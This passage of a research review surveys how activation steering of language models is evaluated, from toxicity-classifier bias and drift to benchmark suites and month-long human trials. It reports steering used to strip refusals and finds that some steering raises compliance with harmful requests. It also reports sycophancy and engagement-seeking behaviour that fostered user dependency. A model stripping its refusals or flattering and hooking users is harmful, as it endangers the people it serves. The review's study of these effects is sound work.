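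Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 when they measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity. They also tested different strengths of GeDi, a method that combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. Perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English without GeDi, and almost 400 times as high at the highest strength.

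Human ratings did reveal the problem in this study, because Xu and colleagues asked about more than toxicity and chose prompts in both dialects. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the original and detoxified models for 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified texts less toxic but generally worse, and quality fell more for African-American English. The biggest difference was in whether the text stayed on topic.

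Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled data behind the toxicity classifiers. If annotators too often mark text in a dialect as toxic, a method that steers a model away from "toxic" text also steers it away from the dialect. They expect similar side effects when steering for other attributes, such as sentiment, if the labels are biased. The same could happen with steering vectors built from labelled examples, although their experiments didn't include any.

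### A classifier that changed without notice

Perspective's scores also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. Of the 25,000 sentences originally in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still scored in that range.

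Changes to the classifier can make a new method look better than it is. Papers often copied older methods' scores from earlier publications and scored only their own texts with a newer, more lenient version of the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts from UDDIA, a method published months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Once every method was scored with the same version, UDDIA compared less well with its competitors than the original paper had reported. Rescoring also moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place on the HELM benchmark, though the ranks of the least toxic models hardly changed.

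Welbl and colleagues also report a 17-fold reduction on non-toxic prompts compared with the previous best result, from .17 to .01. The .17 comes from the 2020 paper, which used GPT-2 as its base model and may have used another version of Perspective, so comparisons among Welbl and colleagues' own methods are much more reliable.

Hartmann and colleagues add that many researchers drew conclusions Perspective couldn't support. Some used its toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility, which are not the same as toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 score above .33 against human coders' labels for incivility. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The limit didn't affect 20-token continuations, but it would have left most of a long chatbot answer unscored.

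Using the same classifier, Perspective, to label, filter and grade text can also hide what a filter removes. If the classifier wrongly flags a dialect, filtering removes that dialect from the training data, and the model then gets a better toxicity score for rarely writing it. Welbl and colleagues found out what their training-data filter had removed only because they measured that loss separately.

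### What the closure means for old results

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the shutdown, researchers won't be able to score new texts with Perspective, so they can't compare a new steering method with published results on the same scale or check whether an old result still holds under the latest version.

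Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers study the classifier's errors and compare a successor with it on the same texts. Researchers could also train a new classifier to imitate the archived scores, but it would probably be least reliable on unusual texts, and strongly steered output is often unusual. It is better to rescore the generated texts from all the older studies with one current tool or have new annotators rate them. This isn't possible for studies that published only their scores.

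### Whether LLM judges bring the same dependence

LLM judges could replace classifiers such as Perspective, and they seem to be more accurate on ordinary sentences. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. They tested ten models as judges with different prompts and scales. The judges' average scores were off by 0.16 points, while Perspective's were 0.82 points too low. Part of that gap comes from converting Perspective's probabilities into ratings of intensity, which they were not meant to be. The sentences came from a language model prompted to vary their toxicity, so the results may not apply to steered text.

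In the same study, the choice of judge model affected the result more than the prompt or the scale did. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral".

New versions of an LLM judge can change the scores as much as Perspective's retraining did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of research proposals and changed nothing else. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, all five version changes made the judge measurably stricter or more lenient, with no consistent direction.

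A team that uses a company's hosted model depends on that company much as Perspective's users depended on Jigsaw. LLM judges don't require this dependence, because researchers can download an open-weight model, keep the exact version and publish their prompt and settings, which was never possible with Perspective. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them.

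Keeping a fixed version of the classifier makes results repeatable but preserves the classifier's biases. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that they matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, including two recent systems built on language models. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful messages from harmless ones with similar wording.

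Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too. For a steering study, the control set could include steered and unsteered texts in several dialects, with human ratings for each. The team could then see whether a new judge gives different scores and whether those scores are closer to the human ratings.

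## Automated test suites that measure side effects

Several groups have built test suites that let researchers measure more than a single classifier can before they turn to human raters. The suites detect losses that no reader would notice, such as lower exam scores or weaker resistance to harmful requests. They are less useful for judging how steered text reads to people, because they rely on LLM judges for this, and researchers have checked those judges against people only lightly or not at all.

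### AxBench's three scores

AxBench set the pattern for much of this work. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, steered Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answered ordinary instructions. An LLM judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: one for how well it incorporated the concept (C), one for how closely it related to the instruction (I) and one for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

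$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The harmonic mean of the three scores is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. An answer with 2, 0 and 2 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

Both answers would get a perfect score if they were judged on the concept score alone. So would an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge to a user who asked for a pasta recipe, and perhaps one that repeated the word "bridge" fifty times. The harmonic mean is 0 for these last two answers.

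Calculating the harmonic mean separately for each answer also matters. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the concept but ignore the request (2, 0, 2), and the other half do the reverse (0, 2, 2). The three scores average 1, 1 and 2, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 1.2. Scored separately, each answer gets 0, which is fairer because no answer did both things.

The overall score also doesn't measure how much steering reduces quality, because a good answer that leaves out the concept gets 0, the same as gibberish. An overall score of 1.5 could come from slightly weak relevance, fluency or concept expression, which would need quite different fixes.

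Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions for each concept and calculated the final score on the other half. This prevents a lucky setting from inflating the result, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases, since the same judge scored both halves. In these tests, prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. The only steering method that could compete with them was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues had developed.

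### Effect against side effects

Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency. SteerScope, the suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, adds twelve metrics to AxBench's three scores. Eleven of the fifteen measure side effects on relevance, fluency, language understanding, general knowledge, maths, strict instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Three more test whether the steering effect persists in other languages and with less or different training data.

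The researchers combine the side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the eleven results with equal weights. A composite of 0.10 means the model lost 10% of the range on average across the tests.

Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, so the researchers plot a curve for each one, with the gain in concept score on one axis and the composite side effect on the other. Stronger steering generally increases both. One method clearly beats another only if it achieves a larger effect with smaller side effects. On either of the two Gemma-2 models, no activation steering method beat prompting in this sense. (In the prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction for each concept.)

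A-PSR, a method that learns how strongly to steer each token at every layer, raised the concept score on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. In a smaller English test on the same model, it raised the concept score by 1.41 points, compared with 1.08 for prompting. A-PSR also had the better overall score in that test, so a team that used only AxBench's scores would have preferred it to prompting.

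In the English test, A-PSR lost about 10% of the range on relevance and 5% on fluency. If it did similarly in the main experiment, its losses on the other nine side-effect metrics must have averaged about 13% to produce a composite of 0.12. This rough calculation suggests that someone reading the answers would have seen only the smaller part of the damage.

Some weak steering interventions improved the 2B model's general knowledge score, and the gains vanished or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction. This suggests that the steered concept and the tested skill overlap inside the model, which fits Braun's explanation of side effects.

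The tests in other languages best show what a concept score alone can miss. The researchers applied steering built from English data to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the mean-difference vector on the 2B model, the gain in concept score was about 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The same happened with most methods that had a reasonable effect in English. On the 2B model, relevance losses grew for 11 of 13 methods and fluency losses for 9. On the 9B model, they grew for 14 and 10 of 15. One exception was FLAS, which lost more than half of its concept gain on the 2B model.

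The researchers compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so a judge that is stricter about Korean shouldn't affect the result much, but one that is worse at recognising damaged Korean would.

### What the weights decide

Any single score for side effects depends on how the tests are weighted. Suppose method A loses 0.02 on ten tests and 0.30 on the eleventh, while method B loses 0.05 on all of them. With equal weights, A's average loss is slightly lower (0.045 against 0.050). If the eleventh test gets half the weight, A's average loss rises to 0.16 and B's stays at 0.05. If that test measures compliance with harmful requests, many companies would choose B.

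Weighting all metrics equally is also a choice, and it makes social bias count twice as much as fluency in SteerScope, which has two metrics for bias and one for fluency. If steering ruined a model's fluency completely and changed nothing else, the composite would rise by no more than 0.09. In practice other scores would fall too, but readers would probably give fluency far more than an eleventh of the weight.

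Gains on one test can also cancel losses on another. A model that stops refusing anything will comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. If the rate of harmful compliance rises by 0.3 and the rate of false refusals falls by 0.3, the average change is zero, though the model has become much less safe. This may well happen in practice, since the ranking of methods by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with the rankings on most other side effects.

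To test whether the weights explain prompting's good result, the researchers drew a million sets of random weights. When every possible weighting was equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in 99.8% of the draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When the weights were concentrated on a few tests, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Equal weighting isn't the reason for the result, but a team that cares about only one or two side effects should look at those scores directly. Random weights also can't correct for missing tests, because anything the suite doesn't measure has a weight of zero in every draw.

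### Changes in safety behaviour

Most of SteerScope's target concepts are unrelated to safety. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) instead steered models to hallucinate less, show less bias or stop refusing harmful requests, then measured how the other safety behaviours changed. They included refusal because researchers often use steering to study how easily a model's safety training can be removed. The benchmark uses 18 datasets, and the main experiments compare five methods on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

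Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the n datasets outside the target:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}{n}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the change in score on dataset i. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, so changes of 0.3 and −0.3 give an entanglement of 0.3, whereas their average would be zero. However, squaring also makes an improvement count as much as an equally large loss. Entanglement therefore measures how much else has changed, but the individual scores are needed to tell whether the changes are improvements or losses.

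Social behaviours suffered most, with losses of up to 76%. This group covers sycophancy, bias towards the developer's own products, claims to human-like qualities and attempts to keep the user talking. Sycophancy can also rise when researchers steer a model to be warm. Removing refusals made commonsense moral judgements up to 26% worse. Steering against hallucination shifted political views, which few people checking answers for factual errors would think to examine. The shift ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model.

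A steered model can pass standard checks and still be less robust. For example, steering Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. A method with a tiny effect can have an excellent ratio if it has almost no side effects, even though users might not notice any improvement. One method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in two models, yet no method closed even 20% of the gap between the original bias score and a perfect one.

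The size of the side effects depended heavily on how the researchers chose the steering strength. By default, they rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering worked better against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried steering only on prompts that resembled the kind they were targeting. For refusal, this kept the stronger effect, and the side effects stayed close to those with the filter. It worked less well for bias, because the prompts were so similar to ordinary requests that the steering switched on too often.

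### Losses in accuracy

The same filter may explain why two studies disagree about reasoning. Siu and colleagues found that entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%, but Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found that steering lowered one model's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points compared with prompting.

Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, takes a description such as "be funny" and picks which of a model's internal features to adjust. In a test of the tool, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered 171 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU under 14 such descriptions, writing out their reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from 1 to 5 on the requested behaviour and on coherence. Accuracy could be measured without a judge because the correct answers were known.

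| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Readers would notice the problem with the smaller model, whose answers were often barely coherent. The larger model is more worrying because someone who didn't already know the answers could easily miss its errors. Its average coherence was still close to 4, which the rubric describes as "mostly coherent", but it answered about 27% of the questions incorrectly instead of 15%.

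The side effects varied with the requested behaviour. When Auto Steer made the 8B model more "educational and accessible", accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points to 24.7%, roughly what random guessing among four options would achieve. Formatting may explain some of the drop, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong, but Sprejer and colleagues report that these answers were usually incoherent as well.

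Across all answers, coherence and accuracy correlated at about .30, which is too weak for coherence to stand in for accuracy. Even an unsteered model can give coherent answers that are wrong, and pooling all the methods probably inflates the correlation.

Several differences could explain the contrast with SteeringSafety. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, with no filter for damaging settings, and a lower strength might have done much less harm. They also had the models reason in writing, so steering could disturb many more tokens than in SteeringSafety, where Siu and colleagues asked for immediate answers of at most 64 tokens. Neither study shows whether steering generally damages reasoning.

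Side effects also depend on the choice of vector. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered the 7B Llama 2 chat model with several kinds of vector. Contrastive activation addition changed average scores on four capability benchmarks by no more than one percentage point. A vector from principal component analysis, which follows the direction in which the activations vary most, lowered reading comprehension scores by 20 points and MMLU scores by 14. In the 13B version of the model, the principal component method lowered reading comprehension scores by only 4 points and did not lower MMLU scores.

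### Reliability under changed prompts

Ding and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether steering keeps working when the prompt changes. They fixed the steering strength in advance and set three tests, or gates. The first requires steering to raise the probability of the target answer by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, with a consistent effect across questions. The second allows general capability to fall by at most two percentage points. The third requires the model to keep at least 80% of its target-answer probability under every change to the prompt. The changes included assigning the model a role, replacing the option letters with numbers and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

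Eight combinations of model and method were tested against all three gates on questions about refusal. All eight failed the first gate. The four that used contrastive activation addition passed the second, and the four that used ITI failed it. Only Gemma-7B with contrastive activation addition passed the third.

That pass means less than it seems to. These are the probabilities of the target answer with contrastive activation addition:

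| Model | Normal question | Base64 question | Share kept | Third gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | .77 | .51 | .66 | Fail |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | .75 | .48 | .64 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .66 | .50 | .76 | Fail |
| Gemma-7B | .58 | .48 | .83 | Pass |

Each question had two options, so all four models were essentially guessing when they saw Base64. Gemma-7B kept the largest share only because it had started closest to .50. A small model that can't decode Base64 would guess with or without steering, so the result doesn't show that steering in particular is fragile. The milder changes are more informative. For example, assigning a role raised the target probability for three of the four models and lowered it for Qwen.

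The verdicts also depend on cut-offs that Ding and colleagues chose by inspecting development data. Gemma-7B failed the first gate because steering raised its probability from .42 to only .58, short of the required .70. Llama-2-13B-Chat reached .75 but had started at .67, so its gain was too small. Requiring both a sizeable gain and a high final level seems reasonable, but even a good steering method could fail such a test if the model already behaved fairly well.

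A more basic problem with using multiple choice for this is that a method could raise the probability of the right option, and even pass all three gates, without changing what users read, as with the refusal vectors that Gao, Peng and colleagues tested.

### How far the suites close the gap

The suites are at their best where there is a correct answer. Accuracy on exam questions doesn't depend on a judge's taste, and thousands of automatic tests can reveal a loss of a few points that no panel of readers would find. For free text, the suites mostly replace one automated scorer with several, and their human checks are uneven:

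| Suite | Scorer for free text | Check against people |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, by Wu and colleagues | LLM judge | Five raters, 30 texts each |
| SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | GPT-4o-mini, with Llama 3.1 for harmful requests | None of its own, relies on AxBench's |
| SteeringSafety, by Siu and colleagues | Three different models | 200 outputs, plus an earlier study for social behaviours |
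| FaithSteer-BENCH, by Ding and colleagues | No free text | None |
| Auto Steer test, by Sprejer and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | None |

AxBench's judge correlated with its human raters at .58, about as well as the raters correlated with one another (.57). This is some support for the three scores in English, but SteerScope also uses them in four other languages, where its findings about relevance and fluency are among its most interesting.

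Siu and colleagues checked 100 outputs for harmful compliance and 100 for factual errors, drawn from all their models, methods and settings. Their labels agreed closely with the automated judge's, with a κ of .92 for harmful compliance and .86 for factual errors. They didn't check the social behaviours because they felt they lacked the context to label them consistently. They cite an earlier study with an average κ of .71 and advise treating the social behaviour results as trends. So the benchmark's largest losses are in the scores with the weakest validation. Judge errors are unlikely to fully explain a loss of 76%, but they could easily account for small differences between methods.

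Sprejer and colleagues adapted their coherence scale from research in which GPT-4's scores correlated strongly with human ratings. But they changed the scale and used a different model, and they list the lack of a human check as a limitation. Their accuracy results don't depend on that check.

None of the five suites measures how strongly readers perceive the target attribute, or whether they perceive something else along with it. A text steered towards anger could score 2 each for concept, relevance and fluency even if readers perceived as much disgust as anger in it. The suites also don't measure how much readers differ from one another, or how readers perceive a steered model over a long conversation.

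More metrics would help with some of this, but researchers can only add a metric for a side effect they have already thought of. For example, Konen and colleagues' restaurant-review vector produced a food-filled account of family life. Any reader would notice how much of it is about food, but it could still receive full marks on all three AxBench scores.

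## Experiments in which people talk with steered models

Ratings of a text don't measure how it affects the reader. A rater can score a reply 90 out of 100 for warmth without feeling closer to the chatbot, and a user can grow attached over several weeks without noticing that the replies are unusually warm. To measure such effects, researchers have to randomly assign people to talk with differently steered models and then compare the people in each group.

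In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,500 people talk with Llama-3.1-70B, steered to be more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model's replies include jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, statements about itself and expressions of care for the user.

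### From automated scores to 297 raters

The researchers had a language model write examples of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies, some of them within longer conversations. They trained a steering vector on about 10,000 prompts instead of calculating it as the difference between two averages. They then used automated scores to choose the vector and a workable range for the steering strength, λ. A positive λ makes the model warmer and more sociable, while a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

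The researchers preferred a steering vector to a prompt because they could adjust its strength in small steps and participants couldn't easily override it by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

In a calibration study, 297 people rated the model's behaviour. Each person read three prepared conversations, one unsteered, one with a negative steering strength (λ) and one with a positive λ, and then chatted with a model at a random λ between −1.5 and 1.5. After each conversation, they rated the model on scales from 0 to 100, six for relationship-seeking (such as "cold" to "warm") and three for coherence. They also rated how likeable and engaging the model was and said how much they would pay for a month's access, up to £30. In separate tasks, they ranked models with different strengths side by side.

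Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the steering strength λ. Coherence had no significant linear trend between −1 and 1, but the trend would also be flat if coherence fell equally at both ends, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted curves and compared each strength with the unsteered model. They had seen signs of deterioration at −1.5 and 1.5, so they used only −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the trials.

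### Two trials with fixed steering strengths

For the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five steering strengths for the whole trial. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, with a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. 1,820 people reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ detectably between groups.

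A second trial used the same strengths and topics, but its 1,506 participants had only one session with the AI. About a month later, 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey.

The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models (λ above zero) with people who had relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial. The first seven outcomes are in points on a 0–100 scale, and the two health outcomes are in standard deviations (SD).

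| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | 6.0 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool | 14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
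| Social health | 0.04 SD (not significant) |

People found the warmer models more appealing but no more helpful, and thought the warmer models remembered them better. Even when the models had no memory, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points higher on whether they seemed to remember earlier conversations. Scoring the transcripts for remembered facts would not have explained this difference.

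### Where liking peaked

A team that steered for the highest relationship-seeking score would choose λ = 1. But participants found the models most engaging at about 0.5, and attachment, the view of the AI as a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship also peaked there. The researchers modelled each outcome y as a curve:

$$y = b_0 + b_1\lambda + b_2\lambda^2 + b_3\lambda^3$$

For liking and attachment, $b_1$ was positive and the other two coefficients of λ were negative, so the curve rises at first and then bends down. With invented values of 60, 6, −4 and −3 for the four coefficients, y would be 53 at λ = −1, 60 at 0, 61.6 at 0.5 and 59 at 1. The trials tested no strengths between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be noticeably above or below 0.5.

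This result didn't strictly require a month-long trial. Participants in the calibration study had also rated how much they liked the model, and an automated scorer that predicted liking well could in principle find the same peak. A scorer for the target attribute would miss it, because its scores would correctly keep rising as the model got warmer.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at λ = 1 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They consider incoherent text an unlikely cause, given the calibration results. Their explanation is plausible, but the trials didn't test it against others, such as that participants found very effusive replies tiring.

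To measure how warm ordinary chatbots are, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models for relationship-seeking on 100 prompts. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as their steered Llama at λ = 0.28. They conclude that current models are close to the steering strength with the greatest impact on people. This assumes that two models with the same score from an LLM judge affect people similarly, which nobody has tested, and the models could differ in many other ways that matter to a user.

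### What changed over four weeks

In the first conversation, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or about 3.6 in total. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding models.

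Scoring texts one at a time could not have shown this. Each participant had the same model, vector and λ all month. Even a scorer that perfectly predicted a new reader's reaction would probably have given the replies in week four about the same average score as those in week one, because the change was mostly in the participants. The conversations may have changed a little too, as people found new things to write about and some of the models received summaries of earlier chats. But these summaries had no detectable effect on how engaging people found the models, so they probably don't explain the trend.

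The trend also matters for training because developers often train chatbots on people's preferences after a single exchange, when warmth appeals most. In this trial, the warmer models' advantage in ratings was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the last.

Attachment, however, grew over the weeks. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and by a further 0.6 points for each unit of λ. Over the same period, people felt less and less connected and understood, especially with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a decoupling of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction.

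The growth in sadness is weaker evidence than the overall difference of 6 points. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. Their answers could reflect either a reaction to the end of the study or a bond that had been growing all month. The extra growth for warmer models was also only just significant (p = .045).

The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of them, while 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the paper treats as a sign of dependency. The 23% is hard to interpret by itself, because random ups and downs could have put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible patterns even if nobody's feelings had really changed. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. It implies that talking with a relationship-seeking model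 instead of a relationship-avoiding one increases the share of people with the dependency pattern by about 4 percentage points, or one additional person for every 23.

The only measure of behaviour was whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. In the four-week trial, 44% did so. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models, but it was also raised at λ = −1, so the average difference between warm and cold models wasn't significant. Researchers who tested only one warm and one cold version could easily have concluded that steering had no effect on goodbyes.

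In Kirk and colleagues' study, 44% of people said goodbye after a month. The reported odds ratio of 2.02 implies that about 28% did so after a single session, so people were roughly 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month, though the paper says twice as likely. Many of the goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness.

### Mood, health and beliefs

Participants felt slightly better after talking with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month. The trial found no clear effect on emotional or social health. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the trial, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The 95% confidence interval for the effect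 of relationship-seeking was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 for social health. These intervals make anything more than a very small average effect unlikely, although a few vulnerable people could still have been helped or harmed.

It is less clear whether a month of talking with an AI is good for people at all. The abstract states that four weeks of use "conferred no discernible benefit to psychosocial health", but the body of the paper reports that people who debated policy for a month had better emotional health afterward than people who had a single session. Those who discussed emotional topics for a month did not. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-session or the four-week trial, so the benefit may come from differences between the two groups of volunteers.

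The four-week trial also changed what people believed about AI in general. Those with relationship-seeking models scored 4.9 points higher on a set of questions about whether AI systems are really conscious and have feelings. In the one-session trial, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant, and the models had no significant effect on plans to seek AI companionship. Lasting effects of this kind seem to require repeated conversations. But the trials also differed in timing. People in the one-session trial answered these questions a month after their conversation, so a short-lived effect might already have disappeared.

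### Sycophancy, which the rating scales left out

Participants can also miss side effects that automated tests detect. When Kirk and colleagues ran their steered model on a sycophancy benchmark, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials with participants only used values from −1 to 1, so the rate probably varied less in them. Participants rated warmth, coherence, likeability, helpfulness and attachment, but not whether the model agreed with them too readily. Some may have rated the model as more likeable because they enjoyed the agreement.

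Users also have trouble detecting sycophancy, because a single pleasant, coherent conversation may contain no sign of it, just as it may contain no sign of lost exam accuracy. A user who is told their plan is excellent can't see what the model would have told someone with the opposite plan. Software can give the model both plans and compare the answers.

The result also makes the trials harder to interpret. They measured the combined effect of everything the vector changed, so some of the attachment may be a response to flattery instead of warmth. This matters for the claim that relationship-seeking itself causes attachment, though hardly for a company that plans to use the same vector. To separate the two effects, researchers could add a group whose model is as warm as the steered one but no more sycophantic than the original. They could also compare topics, because the model was instructed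 to argue for a given policy in the political debates and so probably had less room to agree with the user.

Researchers can ask people about sycophancy directly, using the questionnaire from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which is based on three studies with about 290 people each. In the first, participants read a conversation between a chatbot and another person, then rated how much they agreed with statements about the chatbot. Adding the questionnaire to a steering study would take little time. It might work less well for people rating their own conversations, since flattery is probably easier to recognise when someone else receives it.

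### How far the trials generalise

Random assignment to steering strengths provides good evidence that steering caused the differences between those groups. But the trial tested only one trait and one model, and a vector for anger or humour might have quite different effects over time. All the participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific, and they talked because the study required it. Someone who found the AI dull after two weeks would normally stop using it, so the trial can't show whether people would choose to keep talking with the colder models they were growing to like.

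Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reports. People may describe a friendly AI in friendly terms without changing much in other ways, and the goodbye task is the only check on this. It would help to know whether participants spent less time with friends or kept using chatbots for company after the study, since their stated intentions are only a rough guide to their behavior.

### Sycophancy experiments that used prompts

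Two other groups used prompts, rather than steering vectors, to make models more or less sycophantic and then had people talk with the models. Their experiments have a similar design and suggest how much the missing sycophancy scale might matter.

In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people talked with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The title gives the main result. Neither version was neutral, so the live experiment can't separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. Effects in opposite directions are easier to separate with the design of the relationship-seeking trials, which used five steering strengths with an unsteered model in the middle.

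Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, included a neutral model. Language models tend to be sycophantic by default, and prompting alone wasn't enough to prevent this, so the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply and then used a second call to remove any validating language. In two of their five studies, they added a third version that challenged the user. Altogether, 3,075 people had 12,766 conversations, and one study lasted three weeks.

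The sycophantic model gave people emotional support straight away, but over time they found interacting with other people more effortful and less satisfying. As with relationship-seeking, a short test would have shown the appeal but not the later harm. This outcome is even further removed from the model's text, because it concerns how users feel about their friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked their models by running benchmarks before the studies, having an LLM judge score a sample of the actual conversations, and asking participants how the model had behaved. Scoring the conversations would be particularly useful in steering research, because a calibration study only shows how a vector works on typical prompts. The scores would show whether the vector still worked on what participants chose to write, and whether its effect stayed constant over several weeks.

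### People who control the steering themselves

In two smaller studies, the participants could influence the steering. Bo and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9b towards preferences such as cheap or luxurious in a study of 14 chatbot users. When asked where to eat, the chatbot might suggest Olive Garden at the cheap end of the scale and a Michelin-starred restaurant at the luxurious end. The researchers compared an interface where users selected the steering strength, one where they calibrated it to their taste, and one where the system learned it from the conversation.

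The steered chatbot's answers matched people's stated preferences better than a prompted chatbot's did (correlations of .44 and .11, respectively). But participants were not significantly more satisfied with the steered versions, nor did they feel significantly more in control. People may not care much about the improvement that the correlation measures, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Even if all 14 participants tried every version, the study would reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

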